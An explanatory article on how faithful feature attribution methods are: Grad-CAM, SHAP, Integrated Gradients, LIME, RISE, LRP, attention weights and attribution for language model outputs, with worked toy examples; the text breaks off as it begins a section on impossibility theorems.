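# The faithfulness of feature attribution methods and how to choose among them

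## What is a feature attribution, and when is it faithful?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each part of an input, meant to show how much that part mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a row in a bank's table of applicants. People want attributions because models are hard to understand directly. A neural network computes its output from millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and a person can't understand the model by reading them. An attribution summarizes the computation for one input in a form people can read quickly, usually a heat map over the image or text.

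Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute attributions, and two methods applied to the same prediction often disagree about which features mattered most, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The usual standard for choosing between them is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, whether or not people find it convincing.

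### The black sheep

ResNet50 is a widely used image classifier, a neural network that takes in a photograph and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran it on a photograph of several sheep, and it predicted a cow. To find out why, they covered copies of the photograph with many random masks, recorded the probability of "cow" for each copy, and gave high numbers to the pixels that tended to be visible when that probability was high. The resulting map has its highest numbers over the one black sheep. They concluded that the network recognised only the white sheep and mistook the black one for a cow, perhaps because its training photographs included few black sheep.

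A feature is one part of the input that receives a number, here a pixel. Other methods score patches of an image, and for text the feature is usually a word or a piece of one. The model score is the single number that the attribution explains, here the probability of "cow". Many methods instead use the logit, the raw value that the network computes for a class before converting all such values into probabilities. The attribution is the list of numbers for this photograph and this model score. If the input x has d features, the attribution is a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d). Some methods allow negative numbers, for features that count against the class, and others do not.

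The same photograph can have a different attribution for each of the model's scores, so we can only say which pixels mattered once we specify the score. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a network gave a picture of two birds a probability of 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". The attribution map for "person" falls mostly on the left-hand bird.

People often use only part of an attribution. A ranking keeps only the order of the features, from the highest attribution to the lowest. A rationale is a subset of the input, extracted as the evidence for an output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the most common rule for choosing a rationale, which is to take the k features with the highest attributions. Suppose a method divides the sheep photograph into four patches and gives 0.5 to the black sheep's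 body, 0.2 to its head, 0.05 to the grass and −0.1 to a white sheep. The ranking is body, head, grass, white sheep. With k = 2, the rationale is the body and the head, and it doesn't show that the body's attribution was more than twice the head's.

The remark about scarce black sheep goes beyond the attribution, because the map concerns a single prediction and the remark is a guess about the training data. Someone could check that guess by counting the black sheep in the data.

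### Looking right

The cow map is convincing because a person might also mistake a dark animal standing in a field for a cow. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and they insist on keeping it separate from faithfulness. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no reader would find it plausible. If we instead asked people which features they would use themselves and presented their answers as the model's "explanation", they would find it entirely plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model.

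For the same reason, a reader who sees an odd-looking map cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Petsiuk and colleagues raise the possibility that a classifier might detect cows by the grass around them. A map that highlighted the grass would then look wrong even though it correctly showed what the model used.

The reverse case, a map that looks right but is wrong about the model, is more dangerous. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) produced it deliberately in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained an image classifier after permanently setting to zero the weights connecting the lower part of its internal maps to its final layers, so the bottom 54 of each image's 224 pixel rows (24% of its area) could not affect the output. The network still worked well, with the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of test images, against 90.4% for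 the same design without this change. They then made 200 test images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the bottom strip, and applied eight related attribution methods.

Seven of the eight methods highlighted the animal in the dead strip. For Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods for image classifiers, the Euclidean norm of the map inside the strip was about 22% of the norm of the whole map. A uniform map would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM did favour the part of the image that the network could use. But the correct figure is zero, and a user who saw two highlighted animals would naturally conclude that the network had used both. Grad-CAM highlights the strip because it gives each of the network's internal maps a single weight before adding them up, so a map that matters because of its upper half also adds highlighting in its lower half. The eighth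 method, HiResCAM, weights each position separately and left the strip blank, but it blanked out 61% of the image in all, including a large area that the network could use.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, which destroys what the network has learned. The Guided Backpropagation method kept producing the same crisp outline of a bird throughout. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) explains that the method partly reconstructs the input image, and that this reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision.

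Researchers disagree about how much this counts against the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes specially designed tasks, with modified versions of the check, on which Guided Backpropagation does as well as plain gradients. Grad-CAM passed the check of Adebayo and colleagues, yet it highlights animals behind a wall. Failing such a check is good evidence against a method for the task at hand, but passing it is rather weak evidence in the method's favour.

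People do not seem to notice when an attribution map misleads them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment in which participants used attribution maps to judge how much the picture and the caption each mattered to classifiers trained on captioned pictures. The experimenters knew the approximate answer from how they had built the data. Participants were highly confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

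Faithfulness matters most when someone acts on the explanation. A developer may use an attribution to find a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with it, such as the grass in pictures of cows. If the attribution misses the grass, the developer fixes the wrong thing. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found in controlled experiments that training a model to give more plausible explanations did not by itself make it rely less on a spurious feature. A lender that refuses a loan needs faithful explanations because United States law requires it to give the applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. A doctor may want to check that a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a convincing but unfaithful attribution would encourage the doctor to trust it for the wrong reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest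 that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

### Behaviour and mechanism

The definition of faithfulness refers to "what the model does", a vague phrase that people take to mean either the model's behaviour or its mechanism. Behaviour is how the model's output changes when its input changes, and mechanism is the internal steps that turn an input into an output. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sorting programs. One takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its place. The other splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. The two programs produce the same result for every list, so their behaviour is identical even though their mechanisms differ.

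The same can happen with neural networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models can behave identically while one relies on robust features of the input and the other on brittle shortcuts. Petsiuk and colleagues computed the sheep map entirely from the classifier's outputs on masked photographs, so two such models would get the same map, apart from chance differences in the masks. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues similarly that measures of faithfulness give identical results for two models that compute the same outputs in different ways internally.

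Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants from an explanation. Some researchers require that models with the same outputs for all inputs receive the same explanation. This requirement assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg found in much of the literature. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption, and the sorting programs seem to be enough to refute it. The requirement is still sensible for explanations of behaviour, though. If two lenders' models would make the same decision about every possible applicant, a refused applicant loses little by getting the same reasons from both.

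Most tests of faithfulness measure behaviour. Shanklin and colleagues, who review such tests, observe that the tests have access to the model only through its scores on inputs. Yet faithfulness is often described in stronger terms. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, for example, define it as capturing the "true underlying decision-making process of the model". That sounds like a description of the model's internal mechanism, which is what many readers want. In the sheep example, they would like to know whether the network responded to the dark colour, the outline of the body or the lack of visible wool, and at what stage it went wrong. The map shows which pixels raised the "cow" score but, as Barez and colleagues say of attribution methods in general, it does not show how the network represents those pixels or uses them across its layers.

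A comparison in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) suggests that plausible attributions are also a poor guide to mechanism. For language models that detect biased news text, the study measured how plausible their attributions were and how well a circuit, a small part of the network's internal machinery, accounted for their behaviour. Models from the RoBERTa family had some of the most plausible attributions, but their circuits often accounted for their behaviour rather poorly. Several models from the BERT family showed the opposite pattern.

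### Why there is no answer key

There is normally no known correct attribution to check a feature attribution against. People can't supply one because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. An outline that someone has drawn around the object is also unsuitable, because the model may rely on something outside it. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. An attribution map that correctly highlighted the road would be scored lower for including pixels outside the car.

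Even a researcher who has every weight of a network lacks a correct answer to check an attribution against, because the weights do not settle what "how much this feature mattered" means. Imagine a photograph with two black sheep, either of which is enough for a high "cow" score. Covering either one alone changes nothing, but covering both makes the score collapse. One could say that neither sheep mattered or that each deserves half the credit, and the weights are consistent with both answers. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues could show that Grad-CAM was wrong only because they had built the network so that one strip of the image could not affect its output, and even then they knew the right answer only for that strip.

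Researchers therefore infer faithfulness from experiments on the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models' explanations of their own answers, states the underlying idea that someone who has seen a faithful explanation should be better at predicting what the model will do with similar inputs. For an attribution, the obvious experiment is to remove the features with high numbers and see whether the model's score falls. Such experiments measure faithfulness only indirectly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), different indirect measures rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

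Removing features can also make the result hard to interpret. A photograph with a blacked-out patch where a sheep used to be is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on. If the "cow" score falls, the sheep may have been the evidence, or the network may be responding erratically to an unfamiliar picture. Unfamiliar inputs can also raise a score misleadingly. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if one uncovers an oval region of a photograph on a blank background, the classifier may report a balloon.

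*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this worry in its definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. The attribution must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when one alters the input or the model's internal state in specified ways, and the model's training must have covered alterations of that kind. Most models in use had no such training, so many published attributions would fail this definition however accurate their predictions were.

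Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, which may be too strict for practical purposes. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and there will always be some input on which it departs from the model. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular set of similar inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. A method might work well for judging whether film reviews are positive and still be useless for question answering.

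## How do the main methods compute their scores, and what does each leave out?

Most attribution methods compare the model's output for the real input with its output for another input, such as a blank image, a copy with a patch missing, or a copy changed very slightly, and turn the differences into one number per feature. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to five choices that users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow from the reference input to the real one, which altered copies to try, and which rule to use for passing a score backwards through a network. In a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two attributions of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

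In this section, f is the function that turns an input x into the model score, and x′ is the reference input. A model run, or forward pass, computes f once. Neural networks also allow a backward pass, which computes the gradient (the rate at which f changes as each feature changes) for all features at once. Methods that use a backward pass require the network's weights, so they are unavailable to someone who can only send inputs to a company's model and read the outputs.

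### Removing a feature or nudging it

Occlusion is the simplest method. It replaces one feature with something neutral and records how far the score falls:

φ_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

Occlusion scores a feature by removing it and measuring how far the model's output falls. It needs only the model's outputs, and it takes one run per feature plus one for the original input. For images, people usually slide a square over the picture instead of removing single pixels. When Petsiuk and colleagues compared occlusion with their own method, RISE, they moved a 64 × 64 square across photographs of 224 × 224 pixels in steps of 8, which comes to 441 positions if the square stays inside the picture. The scores can depend on what fills the square, since a black square and a blurred one may lower the output by different amounts. Occlusion also doesn't measure the effect of removing two features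 at once.

The gradient method measures how the score responds to a small change in each feature, rather than to the feature's removal. It sets φ_i = ∂f/∂x_i, the slope of the score with respect to feature i, and computes all the slopes with one forward and one backward pass. In effect, it replaces the model with its tangent plane at x, so it is accurate only for very small changes. Gradient times input sets φ_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, which would be the feature's whole contribution if the slope stayed constant between x_i and zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this a reasonable starting point because people who debug linear models multiply each coefficient by the feature's value.

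In a neural network, the slope usually changes as the feature's value changes. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply and then levels off. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, so the feature has a large effect. But the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so both gradient methods give the feature a small attribution. Researchers call this saturation. A common variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. Its maps are less grainy, but it is still a local method, so the average slope is also small if the curve is flat across the range the noise covers.

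Occlusion and gradients can give misleading attributions when features interact, as two small functions show. Let both features be 1 in the input and 0 in the reference input. The function x₁·x₂ behaves like a logical AND, since its output is 1 only if both features are present. Removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives (1, 1), and the gradient is also (1, 1). These attributions add up to 2, although the output is only 1. The function x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ behaves like a logical OR, since either feature is enough for an output of 1. Removing one feature changes nothing and both slopes are zero, so both methods give (0, 0). The same thing happens in the photograph with two black sheep, where both methods assign no importance to either sheep.

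### The reference input and the path

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids saturation by averaging the slope over the whole way from the reference input to the real one:

φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves along a straight line. With an all-black reference image, the photograph fades in from black while the method records the gradient at each step. For the levelling-off curve above, the average slope between 0 and 1 is 0.993, which equals the whole rise.

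That agreement holds in general. As α increases, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum over features of slope times speed, and adding up these changes from start to finish gives the total difference in score. The attributions therefore satisfy completeness:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. With completeness, an attribution of 0.2 accounts for 0.2 of the model score. Gradients lack this property, and occlusion generally does too.

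In practice, implementations approximate the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because its score was highly nonlinear. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the right value and to use more gradient computations if they don't. This is a good check of the arithmetic, but it can't show that the method has divided the total correctly among the features, since an incorrect division can have the same total.

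Even for a linear model, the choice of reference input can change the sign of a score. Suppose a lending model adds 2 points for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns $50,000 while the average applicant earns $60,000. The gradient for income is 2. Gradient times input gives 100, and so does Integrated Gradients with a reference input of zero. If the reference input is the average applicant, Integrated Gradients gives 2 × (50 − 60) = −20. All three numbers are correct, but a refused applicant presumably wants the −20, because it shows that income counted against the application compared with other people's.

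For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black reference image, because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is near zero. But a pixel that is already black has x_i − x′_i = 0 and gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the network relied on it, so black would be a poor reference for the photograph with the black sheep. For text, they use a reference in which every word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word in the network) is set to zero. They admit that this does not correspond to any valid text, but defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

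The straight-line path is also a choice, and it affects how credit is divided. In the AND example, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 first leaves the score at 0, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets the full 1. Along the straight line, each feature gets 0.5. Both divisions satisfy completeness, because the total depends only on the endpoints. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Other methods bend the path to avoid flat regions, or start from a blurred picture and sharpen it gradually. A straight line from black passes through very dim photographs, which may not have been in the training data, so some of the averaged slopes may come from inputs where the network's behaviour is arbitrary.

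### What absence means

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, it starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time in a random order, and records how much the score changes when feature i arrives. The attribution is the average of that change over all possible orders. In symbols, with v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are present:

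φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The attributions always add up to the score with all features present minus the score with all features absent, so they satisfy completeness. The method does not require access to the model's internals, but it takes a lot of computation. With 20 features there are about a million sets, and with many more an exact calculation is impractical, so users sample random orders and accept some error. For ensembles of decision trees, however, an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to compute exact values quickly.

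*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularised Shapley value attribution under the name SHAP. It proves that, among attributions that add up across features, only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two other conditions. A missing feature must get zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its attribution must not fall. The proof takes as given a function v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide how to define v(S).

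Lundberg and Lee define the value of a set of known features as the model's average output over inputs that share those features. This average is hard to compute, so they suggest two shortcuts. One is to assume that features are independent and replace the unknown features with values from other rows of data. The other is to assume also that the model is linear and replace the unknown features with their averages, which takes only one run of the model per set.

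The definition and its shortcut can differ even on whether a feature the model ignores gets any credit. Suppose a lending model uses only whether the applicant has a steady job, and returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. The data also has a second column, which the model ignores but which always matches the job column. Half of all applicants have a 1 in both. For one of these applicants, the model's output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the difference to divide between the columns is 0.5. Under the definition, each column gets 0.25, because knowing either one reveals the other. Under the independence shortcut, the job column gets 0.5 and the ignored column gets 0.

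Researchers have argued for both. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum object that the first approach treats association as causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland, with risk management in mind, object that the second runs the model on rows that never occur. The second approach, the independence shortcut, seems better for faithfulness because it gives zero to a column the model ignores, as it should. But to do so, it runs the model on applicants with a 1 in one column and a 0 in the other. This toy model gives sensible outputs for such applicants, but a complicated one might not.

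### One number per feature

For AND, the feature added first contributes 0 and the one added second contributes 1, so averaging over both orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5. For OR, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each value is again 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores because, at a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the slope for each feature is α for AND and 1 − α for OR, and both average to 0.5. The scores from either method therefore can't distinguish AND from OR.

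| Function at (1, 1), with reference input (0, 0) | Gradient and occlusion | Integrated Gradients and Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| AND: x₁·x₂ | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| OR: x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Average: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Sum: x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for AND, OR and a plain average of two features. The gradient and occlusion give different scores for those three, but the same scores for AND and a plain sum. Any function of two on-off features can be written as a + b·x₁ + c·x₂ + e·x₁·x₂, where e measures the interaction, or how much the effect of one feature depends on the other. When both features are on and the baseline has both off, occlusion and the gradient give (b + e, c + e), which counts the interaction twice. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give (b + e/2, c + e/2), which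 splits it evenly. Readers cannot recover e from either pair, and a different formula would not help, because two scores are too few to determine b, c and e.

Someone who sees only the scores (0.5, 0.5) can't tell whether changing the decision requires removing one feature, as it does if the model computes AND, or both, as it does if the model computes OR. Sundararajan and colleagues say that they have not addressed interactions between features. Some later methods, such as the Shapley-Taylor interaction index and Integrated Hessians, also score pairs of features, but a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, too many for anyone to read through.

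Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a reference input of zero. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the reference to the input. Shapley values give 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer Integrated Gradients because it takes less computation, but they call the choice between these two answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

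### Random perturbations

One can also remove many features at random, instead of working through them in order, and look for patterns. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which does this by fitting a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a particular input. For an image, the steps are as follows.

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar pixels.
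2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, using the formula exp(−D²/σ²).
4. Choose a small number K of patches that together predict the scores well, and fit a linear formula to them by weighted least squares.

LIME uses the formula's coefficients as the attributions and gives every patch outside the chosen K a score of zero. It needs no access to the model's internals. With 5,000 copies, it took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about 10 minutes to explain one by the Inception image network on the hardware of the time.

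Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the method. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of greyed-out patches will show that colour was the reason. If the model is far from linear even near the input, no linear formula will describe it well. They note that one can measure how well the formula fits the copies and report this to the user, which is an advantage over a heat map alone. The width σ, another hidden choice, determines which copies count as near the input.

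Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, has almost the same steps but different weights. A copy that keeps s of d features gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. With four patches, copies that keep one or three patches get a weight of 1/4 each, and copies that keep two get 1/8. The weight is infinite for the full picture and the empty one, which forces the formula to match the model exactly on both and so guarantees completeness. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, and with every possible copy in the regression, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. LIME's weights carry no such guarantee. Its coefficients need not add up to the difference in score.

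RISE, the method behind the sheep map, does not fit a formula at all. It averages the scores of the copies in which a pixel was visible. If Mₙ is the nth random mask, N is the number of masks and p is the probability that a pixel stays visible, then

φ_i ≈ (1 / (p·N)) · Σₙ f(x masked by Mₙ) · Mₙ(i)

Petsiuk and colleagues drew each mask as a 7 × 7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarged it smoothly to the size of the picture and shifted it by a random amount. The coarse grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable, and the smooth edges make it less likely that the mask itself will distort the classifier's output. They used 4,000 masks per picture for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50. Some maps were still noisy, especially for pictures with objects of different sizes.

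In a RISE map, a pixel that has no effect on the model gets the average score over all the masks, which may be well above zero, so only the differences between pixels are meaningful. With p = 0.5, RISE gives (0.5, 0.5) for AND and (1, 1) for OR, whereas occlusion gives (1, 1) and (0, 0). RISE therefore scores OR higher and occlusion scores AND higher, although both methods black out features and measure the same model output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 methods by how each one removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines and how it summarises the results. Occlusion and RISE differ only in the summary, since occlusion reports the fall in score when a feature is removed and RISE reports the mean score when it is present.

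### Passing scores backwards

The remaining methods take their numbers from inside the network. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on convolutional networks, which turn a photograph into a stack of small internal maps that keep the picture's rough layout. If A^k is the kth map in the last such layer, Grad-CAM computes

α_k = the average over all positions of ∂f/∂A^k

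L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A^k)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then enlarges L to the size of the picture. The whole calculation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. In VGG16 the internal maps have 14 × 14 positions, so each covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels and the heat map cannot show anything finer.

Grad-CAM's main approximation is averaging the gradient over positions, which caused the false highlights in the dead strip. The ReLU discards all evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues defend the ReLU partly because the maps locate the named object less well without it. Better localization is a reason to expect plausible maps, but not clearly a reason to expect faithful ones.

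Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, sets the relevance of the output equal to the model score and hands it back one layer at a time. Suppose unit j has relevance R_j and its inputs contributed the amounts z_ij, each an input value times a weight. The basic rule gives each input a share in proportion to its contribution:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) · R_j

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the attributions add up to the score. When contributions nearly cancel, the inputs receive very large values of opposite sign. With contributions of 3 and −2 they receive 24 and −16, and with 3 and −2.9 they receive 240 and −232. To reduce this problem, the ε-rule adds a small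 constant to the denominator, and the γ-rule favours positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers because the resulting maps do better in tests.

LRP needs access to the network's internals and takes about as much computation as a gradient. It is less clear what LRP approximates, because its scores are defined by its propagation rules. In networks built only from weighted sums and ReLUs with no constant terms, the ε-rule reduces to gradient times input, so it can also miss features whose effect has saturated. Sarpong and Commey warn that in other networks, some rules can give relevance to a feature that the function ignores. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks with identical outputs for which LRP gives different attributions.

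LRP's basic rule only covers weighted sums with fixed weights, so it has to be extended for the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers mix information between words by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input: an attention weight, which sets how much one word draws on another, and a value vector, which carries the content. A rule for this product must specify how to divide relevance between the two, which is the AND problem again, now inside the network. The versions that Sarpong and Commey describe send relevance back through the attention layers and the layers between them, and preserve the total at each step.

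Many people skip all this and read the attention weights themselves. For each word i the network compares a query vector q with a key vector k_i and computes

λ_i = softmax(q · k_i / √m)

where m is the length of the vectors and softmax turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. The weights come free with the forward pass, though only to someone with access to the internals. They leave out a lot. A word with a large weight may have a value vector that adds almost nothing, and information also flows through parts of the network that bypass attention. The weights cannot be negative, so they cannot mark evidence against an output, and they are the same whichever class one wants to explain. Critics have also found alternative sets of attention weights that lead to nearly the same prediction. A method called attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers together,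 after mixing in a term for the information that bypasses attention. This deals with depth but still ignores the content of the value vectors.

### One approximation in different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods are versions of a single procedure. The procedure picks the linear function g that best matches the model f on random variations of the input:

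g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over random ξ

Here ξ is the random variation and ℓ measures the mismatch, either between the outputs of f and g or between their slopes. The methods differ in their choice of ξ and ℓ. The gradient method matches slopes under noise that shrinks towards zero, and SmoothGrad matches them under noise of a fixed size. Integrated Gradients, with a reference input of zero, matches slopes while a random factor between 0 and 1 scales the whole input down. Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP match outputs as features are switched off. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP that works with differences from a reference input) do not fit this scheme.

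On this view, much of the disagreement is unsurprising. Two linear functions that fit a curved surface well in different places will have different coefficients. Han and colleagues prove that no function from the simple class can fit well everywhere unless the model itself belongs to that class. Some disagreement comes only from units. For a linear model on continuous data, methods that add noise recover the coefficients, while methods that scale or switch off features recover each coefficient times the feature's value, as with the applicant whose income counted for 2 or for 100.

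In their experiments, the choice of test largely determined how the methods ranked. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and attributed its predictions for 100 test cases. They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, since a good method's lowest-ranked features should hardly affect the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did well on the kind of change whose effect it approximates.

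### Generated text

Unlike a classifier, a language model that writes an answer has no obvious model score, because it produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes new probabilities after each. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, attribute the logit of the next token at every step and then combine the results. For a 500-token prompt and a 100-token answer, this gives 50,000 attributions before they are combined, plus more for the answer's earlier tokens, which also serve as input. Petsiuk and colleagues similarly made separate heat maps for words in an image caption, such as "horse" and "carriage". They could also make one for a word that the captioning model had not chosen, such as "white".

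Late tokens are a problem for this approach. Once a model has written the first half of a name, the second half follows almost regardless of the prompt, and the prompt's attributions for it will be small even if the prompt supplied the name. One can instead score the whole answer at once through its log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σ_t log P(y_t | prompt, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

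A single forward pass computes the probability of an existing answer, but only for its exact wording. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers that probability, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may now be more likely to give the same answer in different words.

Existing methods can be applied to generative models, though with some difficulty. Gradients still take little compute, but Huang and Chan note that noise can build up over the steps of generation. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, adapts the idea of Grad-CAM to attention layers. It multiplies each token's value vector by an attention-like weight and by the gradient, adds up the products and discards negative totals. Huang and Chan found the network's true attention weights too sharply peaked, so they replaced them with a rescaled similarity between query and key. This spreads the scores over more tokens but makes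 them reflect the model's actual computation less closely.

Perturbation methods need a way to replace a missing word, since simply deleting it often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. ReAGent uses a second language model to generate a replacement that fits, but this takes more runs and makes the attribution depend on the second model's predictions. Value Zeroing instead sets a token's internal representation to zero, and also needs many runs.

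For long prompts, it often makes more sense to treat whole sentences as features. A document usually still reads naturally with a sentence missing, and a user who wants to know where an answer came from can check a sentence more easily than scattered highlighted words. However, a sentence's score does not show which word in it mattered.

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies LIME's idea to sentences. It removes random subsets of sentences from the context, computes the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a sparse linear surrogate, in which most coefficients are zero. If only a few sentences matter, a sparse regression can find them in fewer runs than there are sentences, whereas occlusion must remove each sentence in turn. AT2, a 2025 successor from the same group, uses such removals to learn how much to rely on each part of the attention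 mechanism. It can then attribute new answers from attention weights without further removals.

A linear surrogate over sentences still assigns only one number to each sentence, so it cannot represent interactions between them. The model computes something like AND when the answer combines facts from two sentences, and something like OR when two sentences state the same fact. Both cases are common in long documents. SPEX, another method from 2025, therefore adds terms for groups of features to the surrogate and assumes that only a few of these groups matter. Without some such assumption, the search would be infeasible, since even 100 sentences have more than 10³⁰ subsets.

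## Can any method be guaranteed to show what a model will do?

People usually read an attribution to predict how the model would respond to a slightly different input. A refused applicant who sees a large number next to "income" wants to know whether earning more would raise the score. A developer who sees a number near zero over a watermark wants to conclude that the classifier ignores watermarks. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee that such predictions will be better than random guessing.

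### Guessing as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues make the question precise by fixing an input x, a feature j and a distance δ, and asking how the model's score changes as the feature moves between x_j − δ and x_j + δ. They study two tasks. The recourse task is to determine whether the score rises or falls with the feature, which is what the refused applicant wants to know. Recourse is a person's ability to change a decision by changing something about their input. The developer is interested in the spurious-feature task, which is to determine whether the score stays flat or varies.

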